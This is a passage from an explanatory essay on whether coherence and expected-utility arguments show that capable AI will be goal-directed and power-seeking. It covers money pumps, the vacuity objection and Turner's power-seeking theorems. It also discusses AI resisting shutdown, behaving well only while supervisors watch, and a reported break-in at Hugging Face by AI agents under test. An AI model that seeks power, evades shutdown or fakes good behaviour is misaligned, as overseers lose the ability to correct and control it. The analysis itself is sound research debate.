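- a banana followed by x, over an apple followed by y
- cherries followed by y, over a dragonfruit followed by x
- a dragonfruit followed by y, over cherries followed by x

These choices involve eight different streams, so they cannot form a cycle, and many utility functions over streams fit them. But no stationary preference fits all four. Suppose the person's preferences are stationary and they like y at least as much as x. Then they prefer apple-x to banana-y, like banana-y at least as much as banana-x, prefer banana-x to apple-y, and like apple-y at least as much as apple-x. They would have to prefer apple-x to itself, which is impossible, so if their preferences are stationary, they must strictly prefer x to y. By the same reasoning, the last two choices require them to strictly prefer y to x, which is a contradiction.

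Stationarity has this effect because it links otherwise unrelated choices. Caradonna and Chambers treat it as one of a large family of axioms, including independence, that require a ranking to stay the same when the options are transformed in some way. For any set of such axioms, they characterize which choices would refute the set. If the observed choices are consistent with the axioms, they also characterize which further comparisons come out the same under every preference that fits both, and so which unobserved choices can be predicted.

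### Fine individuation

The shopper contradicts herself only if the bread and cheese she turned down in the first week count as the same outcome as the bread and cheese she bought in the second. We could always say that they don't. *Fine individuation* means counting two outcomes as different whenever anything about them differs, including how they came about.

Dreier points out in *Rational preference* that behavior cannot reveal intransitive preferences if options count as different outcomes whenever they are available at different times or alongside different alternatives. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. These choices look like a cycle, but Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y count as different outcomes, as do the two Xs and the two Zs. The three choices therefore involve six outcomes instead of three, and don't form a cycle.

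Distinctions like this are sometimes reasonable. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. These preferences don't form a cycle if we count staying home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks staying home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying home as a coward.

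Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor whose only aim is a good return. Herb prefers Volkswagen shares to Fiat, Renault to Volkswagen, and Fiat to Renault, so his preferences appear to be cyclic. But if buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault is a different outcome from buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, his preferences are as transitive as Maurice's. Distinguishing outcomes this way would make anyone's preferences transitive.

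Broome replies that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice makes staying home worse, so Maurice may treat staying home when it is cowardly as a different outcome from staying home when it is not. Herb has no such reason to distinguish his two Fiats, so they count as one outcome and his preferences are intransitive.

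This rule depends on a value judgment about which differences are worth caring about. Filipović gives a case where that judgment is difficult. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. We can't say whether feeling silly makes the outcome different unless we already know whether it is rational for him to care about it. If it is, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain pairings shouldn't count too. Broome accepts that his rule requires more than consistency, and he uses the problem to argue against the view, associated with Hume, that any consistent set of preferences is rational.

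Broome's rule is less useful for predicting what a machine will do. Applied to the twitching robot, it would presumably treat two sequences of twitches as the same outcome, since there is no reason to prefer one to the other. That would rule out the indicator utility. But a machine's behavior may depend on a difference that we see no reason to care about.

Dreier wants to avoid ranking people's values, so he suggests a different test. If Maurice distinguishes between two ways of staying home, he should prefer staying home when the alternative is Rome to going mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to staying home is no longer Rome. But he can imagine staying home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like it better than the mountains. If he wouldn't, or if he had never noticed that his preferences went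 in a circle, they are intransitive. Transitivity then rules something out, but we have to ask Maurice what he thinks instead of watching what he does, and we can't ask the robot. Filipović objects that Herb would pass the test too, because he probably does prefer a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault to a Volkswagen.

### States that never come back

Richard Ngo applies the same problem to AI in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a response to Shah's argument. He imagines a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go from there to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks incoherent if the traveler's preferences are over world states, since the traveler could have stayed put and kept the $150. But the traveler might simply like going in circles, which is a preference over *trajectories*, meaning whole courses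 of events. As Shah had already observed, no set of choices is incoherent when preferences are defined over trajectories.

One response is to allow only preferences over states. One of Ngo's two objections is that this excludes goals people actually have. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. We couldn't always tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether she had succeeded, because the records might be lost or forged. Shah suggested a similar example to Ngo, in which a musician wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. We could handle the author's goal by adding to each state an accurate count of the years in which someone read the book. But if we can add whatever we like to the state, we can add the entire history, and then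 the restriction excludes nothing.

The other objection is that the traveler never returns to the same state. By the time he gets back to San Francisco he is older, perhaps sunburned, and he remembers the trip. If a state includes every such detail, his three journeys are choices between different sets of states, so they can't contradict each other. The two-room example avoided this problem only because we treated being in A now and being in A a second later as the same state. People often ignore such differences. If someone turns down an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call them inconsistent, even though the second ice cream comes with the memory of refusing the first. But no theorem requires an agent to ignore these differences.

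Ngo concludes that a claim of coherence can be informative only if we sort outcomes by features people consider important, and that the theorems don't require this. He later noted that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

A commenter on the post suggested a way to choose the categories without asking what is worth caring about. Two courses of events would count as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. Evolution, engineers and markets don't select for one random sequence of robot twitches over another, so all such sequences count as one outcome, and no utility function over these outcomes can favor the robot's actual sequence. This replaces Broome's judgment about what it is rational to prefer with an empirical claim about which differences the processes that produce agents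 respond to. Evidence could show that the claim is wrong about a particular machine.

### What the system would have done

A reviewer of Shah's essay later objected that it was badly misleading to say that all behavior can be rationalized as expected utility maximization. The reviewer gave the example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. If we take food as the resource that matters, the theory makes substantive predictions about how the bacterium should swim, and they could be false. The reviewer added that the argument from histories doesn't work as well when we specify everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise, and that we can often specify this quite well in practice.

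Shah agreed with most of this. He said that it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource for a particular system. He also granted that expected utility maximization is not vacuous if we know the system's counterfactual behavior. He objected to the abstract argument that starts only from the fact that a system is intelligent, because we can't infer its limited resources or its counterfactual behavior from that fact.

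The point about counterfactual behavior seems hard to reconcile with the indicator utility, which matches a system's whole policy, including what it would do after histories that never occur. So knowing what a system would have done is not enough to make attributing a goal to it informative.

Knowing what an agent would have done in other situations can be enough to rule behavior out if we also limit what counts as an outcome. Suppose we watch a robot start in room A and go to B, then A, then B. No fixed pair of unequal rewards for the two rooms fits this. But a reward that depends on both time and room does, such as 1 for being in B after the first second, A after the second and B after the third. Now suppose we learn what the robot would have done if it had started in B. If it would have stayed there for the first second, the same reward function still fits. If it would have switched to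 A, as a robot that always moves would, no reward based only on times and rooms can make both first moves uniquely best. If the reward could also depend on the action, one would still fit, since a reward of 1 for each switch makes always moving best from either room.

Shah may also have had in mind counterfactual choices that a policy doesn't specify. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between every pair of lotteries, whereas a policy gives only one choice of action after each history. Suppose we could offer an agent any two complete histories and see which it would take. If it would take the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, it is not maximizing any utility function over those histories. But this rules out a utility function only if the histories leave out the offer itself. If each history includes a record of what the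 agent turned down, the three offers involve six different histories, and there is no cycle.

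## What the objection does to arguments from coherence

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and three pennies fewer. If it has a dollar and keeps choosing this way, a trader can repeat the cycle 33 times and collect 99 cents.

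Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*, and an agent that would accept a sure loss in this way is *exploitable*. If the agent prefers more money to less, no utility function over fruit and money fits its choices, because those choices imply that an apple and 97 cents is better than the same apple and a dollar.

Examples like this one support a well-known argument about AI. Bales traces the argument to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on the risks of AI. A simple version has five steps:

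1. An agent that does not act as an expected utility maximizer is exploitable.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will not be exploitable.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI will act as an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers seek resources, resist shutdown, and cause a catastrophe if their utility function is even slightly wrong.
5. So a sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous.

The case for step 2 is that developers will work hard to make AI competent, the market will favor the most competent systems, and accepting guaranteed losses is incompetent. Shah's essay on the twitching robot gives another reason. If people could see how to exploit an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could presumably see it too, and would fix the problem if that were worth the trouble.

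The vacuity objection shows that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Step 3 says that the AI's behavior maximizes some utility function, which is also true of the twitching robot. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it doesn't trade. But it doesn't seek resources or resist shutdown either, so step 4 is false if it covers every system that step 3 describes.

The objection also applies to the fruit trades. As Bales points out, the agent might want different fruit at different times. Suppose it gets 10 points for having a banana after the first trade, 10 for a carrot after the second and 10 for an apple after the third, and loses 1 point for each penny it pays. Making all three trades earns 27 points, more than it could get by refusing any of them, so by its own standards it has lost nothing.

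A defender of the argument therefore has to say what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, step 1 rules out no behavior and step 3 is trivial. If outcomes are combinations of fruit and money, step 1 does rule out trading in circles. But then the argument applies only to an AI that cares about which fruit and how much money it ends up with, and the defender has to show that the AI in question cares about these things.

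Shah tests the argument from coherence by considering a deterministic world whose future an AI could predict perfectly. The AI could presumably be just as dangerous there, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would require only that its preferences be transitive. Shah finds it incredible that transitivity alone could imply a catastrophe, and takes this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong.

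The claim that slightly wrong utility functions are dangerous has the same weakness. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and wrongly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. Shah observes that this function is slightly wrong, but the only harm is a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense for utility functions that get an important general concept wrong, and those already look like goals.

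### Starting from an agent that has goals

Some readers think Shah attacked an argument nobody had made. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, says in a review of his essay that Yudkowsky claimed only that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. Omohundro's paper fits this reading because, as Shah himself points out, it defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Shah replies that, whatever the writers intended, many readers came away believing the theorems show that AI will have goals.

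Kosoy's reading removes the bad inference but also most of what made the argument impressive, because examples about pennies and fruit can no longer show that an AI will have goals. She accepts this, writing that knowing goal-directed agents maximize expected utility "doesn't buy us much" because the claim is vacuous without further constraints. She adds that the setting of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't good enough for studying goal-directed behavior, and that her own model of a reasoning agent doesn't look much like expected utility maximization.

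Kosoy has different reasons for expecting goals. Defending the world against dangerous AI would take elaborate long-term plans, and she thinks the ability to make such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah answered that Google Maps plans routes, and people carry out its plans, but it doesn't try to acquire resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works entirely within a map that someone gave it. A generally intelligent system would have to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would imply that resources are useful. She also didn't think having a person carry out the plan would help much, since someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is just an extension of the machine.

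The point about incomprehensible plans is a good one, but it doesn't follow that a system that knows resources are useful will try to get them. The twitching robot could know that a power outlet would keep it twitching and still never move toward one. Kosoy also needs the premise that the system selects its plans for their consequences. That may well be true of any AI that people would find useful, but money pump arguments don't establish it.

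### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tries to preserve more of the original argument. She accepts that any behavior could be coherent, but says the likelihood of different behaviors is what matters. Coherence could make some behaviors more likely without ruling any out.

On its own, this doesn't answer the objection, since learning that a system maximizes some utility function can't change any probabilities either. Grace's argument also depends on the claim that an agent can look coherent from outside while the preferences that produce its behavior conflict. If the agent can notice the conflict and act on it, its behavior will change.

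Her example is an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week for an evenings-only membership, when a less restrictive one was available for $5. Some utility function fits these choices, since the program might value agreeing to things. But suppose it actually wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims differently each time it compares two options. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

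Grace's example of two parked cars addresses the doubt that a machine has preferences apart from its behavior. The couple in one car is happy to sit there. The couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will let the other decide. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle the argument eventually and drive off.

She suggests that the pressure toward coherence can come from the agent itself, from the people or processes that make it, or from competition with more coherent agents. She also expects this pressure to favor some ways of becoming coherent over others. If an agent sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes insists on fifteen, it will probably settle on a fixed rate of about twelve, and is much less likely to develop a taste for the exact sequence of trades it made. A fixed rate also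 wastes less, so the agent will be better at getting whatever it was after, just as a company will achieve more if it doesn't change its chief executive and strategy every week.

Ngo replied in a comment that he didn't know what it would mean for a real agent to be coherent in this sense. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but she suggests in a footnote that what makes something a preference is its tendency to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That describes behavior, so Ngo thinks the original objection still applies.

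He compares utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when they reach zero, and one could prove theorems about this, such as that having more points is always better. Real people can also die from too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, answered that an argument that doctors deciding whom to treat first should act as though patients had health points would be a great advance, even if nobody could define "damage". Ngo agreed that such a number might help in choosing between patients. But he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points, because the number doesn't describe cells or metabolism.

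Ngo's complaint is strongest against the general claim that any AI will face this pressure. In some systems, we can identify the conflict without a general theory of preferences. The couple in the car can each say where they want to go. A program might contain one routine that ranks memberships by quality and another that ranks them by price, and an engineer who read the code could see that they conflict. We would have to study a particular large neural network to learn whether it contains anything comparable.

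Shah replied that Grace had assumed what he was asking for. He thinks the coherence argument works if an agent cares about something reasonably simple, but he denies that intelligence alone shows that an agent cares about anything. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything, and at best questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did.

Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly (having some drive toward something at least some of the time) and having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Coherence pushes agents with weak goals toward strong ones. Shah agreed, and both thought the pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals at all. AI Impacts later summarized the position similarly, as a "non-zero pressure" on AI that already has some minimal degree of goal-directedness.

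This makes the coherence argument informative, but only if another argument first shows that an intelligent machine will have weak goals. Shah considered that other argument the weaker step. He also doubted that coherence was the property to worry about. He was more concerned about systems that consider many plans, predict their consequences, score them by some simple measure and carry out the one with the highest score. An AI that predicted the consequences of plans and explained them to people could be very useful without choosing actions this way.

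It is also unclear how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that after hundreds of thousands of years, human choices are still reliably incoherent in some experiments. Bales points to companies, which face fierce competition and yet often let their boards decide by majority vote. Few companies seem to worry that this can make a board's preferences circular. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

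Bales argues that an AI might have little reason to worry either. A money pump does harm only if someone knows about the circular preferences, has the right goods to trade, and wants to take advantage. That person could also use fraud or threats, which coherent preferences don't protect against. Checking every choice for consistency also takes computing power that the AI could use for something else. A commenter on Grace's post similarly argued that a creature that keeps losing money to one pump could adopt a simple rule against that pump and leave the rest of its preferences alone.

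An AI that builds a successor might even have a reason not to make it coherent. Suppose that the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences would have to give up at least one of these, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to swap C for A, an outcome its maker considers worse. Bales concludes that we should expect only a tendency toward expected utility maximization, strongest in situations that an AI often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk.

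### Training on outcomes

The dispute resumed in 2026, when a commenter on Shah's essay argued that Shah had missed the practical half of the argument. Reinforcement learning usually grades an AI on what it achieves, and a strategy that runs in circles achieves less. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference. Evolution did the same to animals, which is why most of them behave as though they had ranked desires. The commenter's example was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The commenter said that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to manage it.

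Someone replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, for some reason yet to be specified. The second is that if outcomes matter to a highly competent agent, it will pursue dangerous means such as gaining power. Shah argues that the second part is not enough by itself. An agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random, and however competently it satisfied that desire, it wouldn't try to take over anything.

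The person who replied agreed that training can supply the missing reason, especially when developers reward a model for results that a computer can check. They also thought that future powerful AI would probably care almost only about outcomes. But they added that no theorem guarantees this, so people trying to build safe AI may be able to avoid it.

So the two commenters mostly agree about what to expect, but disagree about whether the coherence argument supports that expectation. The reply seems right about this, because what the agent learns depends on what the training rewards. If developers train the fruit-trading agent on how much money it has at the end of the day, it will learn to refuse the trades, since each round costs it three cents. If they instead give it a reward worth two cents for every trade, each round of three trades earns six cents and costs three, so it will learn to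 keep trading in circles.

The break-in is evidence that current training can produce agents whose actions fit together over many steps. It doesn't show that every training method would produce such agents, and we don't need a theorem about money pumps to learn from it.

A forum post from May 2026 describes how one might train an AI to care about its actions instead. Suppose an AI trades shares and cares only about profit. A second AI could get a utility of 1 for doing what the first would do when that is legal, and for making no trade when it isn't. This is a practical use of the indicator utility. The second AI would earn nearly as much if most profitable trades are legal, but it wouldn't break the law to make more.

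The post's guess is that training both systems would cost about twice as much as training one. It acknowledges that the profit-seeking AI might be dangerous before anyone could copy it, and that finding out whether a trade was legal takes much longer than finding out whether it made money. Another problem is that if the first AI gained power legally, the copy would too. A utility function over actions can fit dangerous behavior as easily as it fits twitching, so knowing that an AI has one does not tell us that the AI is safe.

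### What the theorems assume

Other critics reject step 1, that an agent is exploitable unless it acts as an expected utility maximizer. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose work Bales discusses, argued in 2023 that no theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about losses. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, is about avoiding strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

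Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she might well still have no preference, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

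A money pump can exploit her too. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, since she doesn't prefer either. Then she swaps the album for the egg without the dollar, again having no preference, and has lost a dollar for nothing. But her preferences didn't require her to make these swaps, and she can avoid the loss by never taking anything she considers worse than something she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg and a dollar, so she keeps the album rather than take the egg alone. Thornley shows that this rule protects her from every money pump of this kind without making her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can work out what she would do later.

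Shah disputed that this was a new criticism. He said that any statement of a theorem in ordinary English leaves out some assumptions. He had already complained that the theorems assume the agent has preferences, and he said the completeness axiom is one place where they do so. The two eventually agreed about what the theorems prove, but not about whether earlier writers had misdescribed them.

Thornley's claim that the collector can't be an expected utility maximizer is about her preferences among eggs, albums and dollars, so it is compatible with the vacuity objection's premise that every behavior maximizes some utility function. If she always makes the same choice after the same history, an indicator utility fits her policy. It has to be a function of histories, because whether she accepts the egg depends on what she turned down earlier. Bales is interested only in predicting how an AI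 will behave, and for that purpose he suspects that the money pump for completeness works after all.

Bales sees a clearer gap in the case for continuity, the axiom that some gamble between the best and worst of three options is as good as the middle one. Suppose an AI considers some disaster so bad that it won't accept any chance of it in return for an ordinary benefit. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 percent chance of the disaster, and also to remove a 1 percent or 0.1 percent chance. The AI isn't certain to lose by paying, however foolish it may look, because the penny might have saved it from the disaster. Bales says nobody has found a money pump that leads to a certain loss here.

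*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) presents a proof by Shuo Li and Jingni Yang that an agent can satisfy all of Leonard Savage's axioms and still fail to prefer a sure improvement. Savage's theorem, published in 1954, derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. His axioms require infinitely many possible states of the world, and he allowed an agent to bet on any set of them.

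The simplest case has one state for each whole number: 1, 2, 3 and so on. The axioms then imply that each state has probability 0, although one of them is certain to occur. This is possible because Savage requires probabilities to add up only for finitely many events at a time. An agent is now offered a prize worth 1/n units of utility if state n occurs. The prize is better than nothing whichever state occurs. But the first 999 states have a combined probability of 0, and the prize is worth at most 1/1,000 in every later state, so its expected utility is at most 0.001. Repeating this reasoning with more states brings the limit as close to 0 as we like, so the expected utility must be 0, and the agent is indifferent between the prize and nothing.

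When there are more states than whole numbers, the proof needs an additional axiom of set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) describes a similar result. The post says that this indifference is not itself a money pump, and that whether anyone could exploit it depends on further assumptions. But Li says in a separate comment that a simple argument of that sort is available.

Most mathematicians would avoid the problem by requiring probabilities to add up over infinite sequences of events as well as finite ones, which means giving up Savage's assumption that the agent can bet on every set of states. Savage's axioms also can't exactly describe the choices of a machine with finite memory, because it can distinguish only finitely many states.

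## Whether arguments about power-seeking survive the objection

The twitching robot is a counterexample to the claim that every expected utility maximizer seeks resources and resists shutdown. Many people who worry about AI make a weaker claim, that most goals give an agent reason to do these things. This is a version of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different goals favor the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists five such means: staying alive, keeping one's goals, improving one's mind, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, a robot is more likely to achieve its goal if nobody unplugs it, whether that goal is fetching coffee or counting grains of sand.

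One exception can't refute a claim about most goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves something close to the vacuity objection's first premise. If outcomes record which act the agent chose, then for any available act there are infinitely many possible desires that make it the only rational choice. He adds that this doesn't count against instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what an agent is likely to do. A bridge player could be dealt thirteen spades, but we can safely predict that she won't be. That prediction assumes the deck is well shuffled, though, and a prediction about most goals similarly depends on how likely each goal is.

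### Counting rankings

Suppose a robot comes to a fork. Going left leads to outcome x. Going right leads to a second fork, where the robot can choose y or z. There are six strict rankings of the three outcomes, and each outcome comes first in two of them, so four of the six rankings favor going right. If all six are equally likely, the robot goes right with probability 2/3.

We couldn't have concluded this just from knowing that the robot maximizes some utility function. We also assumed that its utility depends only on which of the three outcomes happens, and that all rankings of the outcomes are equally likely.

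Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extend this kind of counting to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and a reward for each state. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V\*(s) be the most discounted reward an agent can expect starting from state s, and let R(s) be the reward for s itself. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

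where γ is the discount factor and E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent gets it whatever it does next, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay in its current state or move to one other state and stay there, the current state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

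These values depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the agent got a reward only for being switched off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold whatever distribution we start with. They take a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, and relabel the states in every possible way. The resulting set is its *orbit*. One action *tends to be optimal* over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favor the first as favor the second. In the example, the six rankings make up an orbit.

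The proof swaps x and y. This turns every ranking that favors left into one that favors right, so at least as many rankings favor right as left. The rankings with z on top also favor right, which gives right more in total.

In Turner and colleagues' general result, going right tends to be optimal at every discount rate if two conditions hold. First, the options after going right must contain a copy of the options after going left, meaning some swap of states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. Second, the agent must be able to reach the states on either side only by taking one of these two turns. If going right also offers an extra option that would be uniquely best under some reward function, then in at least some orbits, more reward functions make going right optimal than make going left optimal.

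Few environments are this symmetric, so their main theorem concerns agents that maximize average reward over an endless future. Only the routine an agent eventually settles into affects this average, and we can describe that routine by the share of time the agent spends in each state. Suppose one set of routines contains a copy of another set, and neither shares a state with any remaining routine that could be uniquely best. Then the first set tends to be at least as likely as the second to contain an optimal routine.

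Turner and colleagues apply a corollary to shutdown. Suppose the robot could remain forever in "off" or in any of 100 other states, and a reward function gives every state a different value. Across all relabelings, each of the 101 states is the best equally often, so shutdown is optimal in at most 1 of every 101. By similar reasoning, most reward functions favor keeping Pac-Man alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

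The theorem is about where the agent ends up, and it doesn't imply that an optimal agent always takes the action that leads to more POWER. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner describes an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because POWER is an average over reward functions, so an action can lead to more POWER by being much better under a minority of them.

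### When outcomes are whole histories

Now suppose the outcomes are whole histories, and the robot also has a second choice after going left, which is to twitch or stay still. There are then two histories on each side, "left, twitch" and "left, still" on one and "right, y" and "right, z" on the other. Of the 24 strict rankings of these four histories, 12 favor each direction, so the tendency to go right disappears.

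Going right still gives the robot a choice of destinations, while going left always leads to x. But a utility function over histories can treat twitching in x and staying still in x as completely different outcomes. As long as each side has equally many histories, however many that is, utility functions of this kind don't favor going right overall. Indicator utilities don't either, since half of all deterministic policies begin by going left and each has its own indicator utility.

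If the robot's utility function over histories is random, so that every history is equally likely to be its favorite, the robot acts as if it tossed a coin at every step. A 50 percent chance of seeking power at one step therefore doesn't make a long series of power-seeking choices likely. Suppose that gaining control of a building takes one particular sequence of 20 choices between two actions. The chance that this sequence is the robot's favorite history is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

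The same counting applies to preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because relabeling the outcomes in such an ordering also relabels them in its utility function. Suppose we start with even odds on left and right, then learn that the robot has coherent preferences over x, y and z. If every relabeling is equally likely, the probability of right rises to 2/3. If we learn instead that it has coherent preferences over the four histories, the probability stays at 1/2. So coherence can be evidence about behavior, but only once we have chosen what counts as an outcome and how to weight the possible preferences.

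The even split also depends on how we count histories. If going left switches the robot off, and a switched-off robot can do only one thing, there is one history on the left and two on the right, so right is favored again by 2 to 1. If we also record which commands the robot would have sent to its dead motor, the two sides can again have the same number of histories.

Gallow's example of a series of prizes shows the same dependence. Each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and the agent has to take the last one if it gets that far, the first prize is its favorite only one time in five, so it will probably wait on the first day. Gallow's outcomes record every choice the agent makes, but the bias toward waiting remains because waiting leads to more possible histories. If taking the first prize led to as many histories,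 the bias would disappear.

### Agents that do not optimize

Real systems rarely find the best possible policy, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument doesn't require them to. They consider decision procedures with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. A procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some way of swapping settings turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

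One example is a procedure whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. It chooses A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the setting from 1 to any of the other five numbers changes the choice from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. In general, if B is large enough to contain several copies of A, most settings lead to B.

We can check this with a clumsy version of the robot at the fork. It gets its favorite outcome with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. It therefore goes right with probability 0.8 if its favorite is y or z, and left with probability 0.6 if its favorite is x. Right is still more likely than left under four of the six rankings.

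Turner and Tadepalli contrast these procedures with a "stubborn" one that chooses A at every setting. The twitching robot is stubborn in this sense, because it would still twitch whatever utility function we loaded into its memory. Retargetability is a claim about how a system's behavior would change if its goal changed. The robot doesn't satisfy it, so retargetability excludes some systems that maximizing some utility function does not.

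Going right is still not a sign of having a goal, because a robot that picked one of the three outcomes at random would also go right two times in three. And the tendency is the proportion of settings in which the robot goes right, so we can't predict what a particular system will do without knowing which settings are likely.

### Which goals training leaves open

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their count gives every relabeling equal weight, though some may be more likely than others because designers try to choose good reward functions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to narrow the count to goals that a trained agent might have.

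They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, meaning that it comes to represent some outcomes as favored and others as disfavored. The *training-compatible goal set* contains the reward functions consistent with the rewards the agent received, and they assume it is equally likely to learn any goal in this set. Then they put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. They prove that one can change its goal to make the agent avoid shutdown without changing any reward it received in training. This lets them apply the power-seeking theorem to the goals that training leaves open, and they conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

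Suppose we train a robot in a building with no off switch, then put it in a corridor that leads to an off switch and two unfamiliar rooms. If its rewards for the three places are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, it will prefer one of the rooms with probability 2/3. Now suppose the training included the switch and taught the robot that using it is worth 0.9. The robot then prefers the switch to both rooms with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With ten unfamiliar rooms instead of two, that probability falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Training on shutdown helps in this model, but less so as the number of unfamiliar alternatives grows.

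Some evidence suggests that training can leave a goal open in this way. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and both goals worked well enough during training. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

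The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is harder to defend. A robot that learned to use an off switch in one corridor would probably treat a similar switch in the next corridor the same way, although reward functions that treat the two switches differently fit its training equally well. A learning method favors some of these goals over others, perhaps the simpler ones. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and Shah wanted an argument for that assumption.

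Training might also favor power-seeking goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an AI with broad goals that people didn't intend would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior, and the high rewards it earned would reinforce those goals. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. But an AI that behaved well because it had good goals would earn the same rewards, so this mechanism alone doesn't make the bad goals more common than the good ones.

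### What random desires favor

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has desires, and that they can be treated as a random sample from all possible desires. He assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent. These numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. In a one-off choice between any two acts, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is making a cup of tea.

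With three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of our estimate of an act's expected utility is proportional to

√Σ P(w)²

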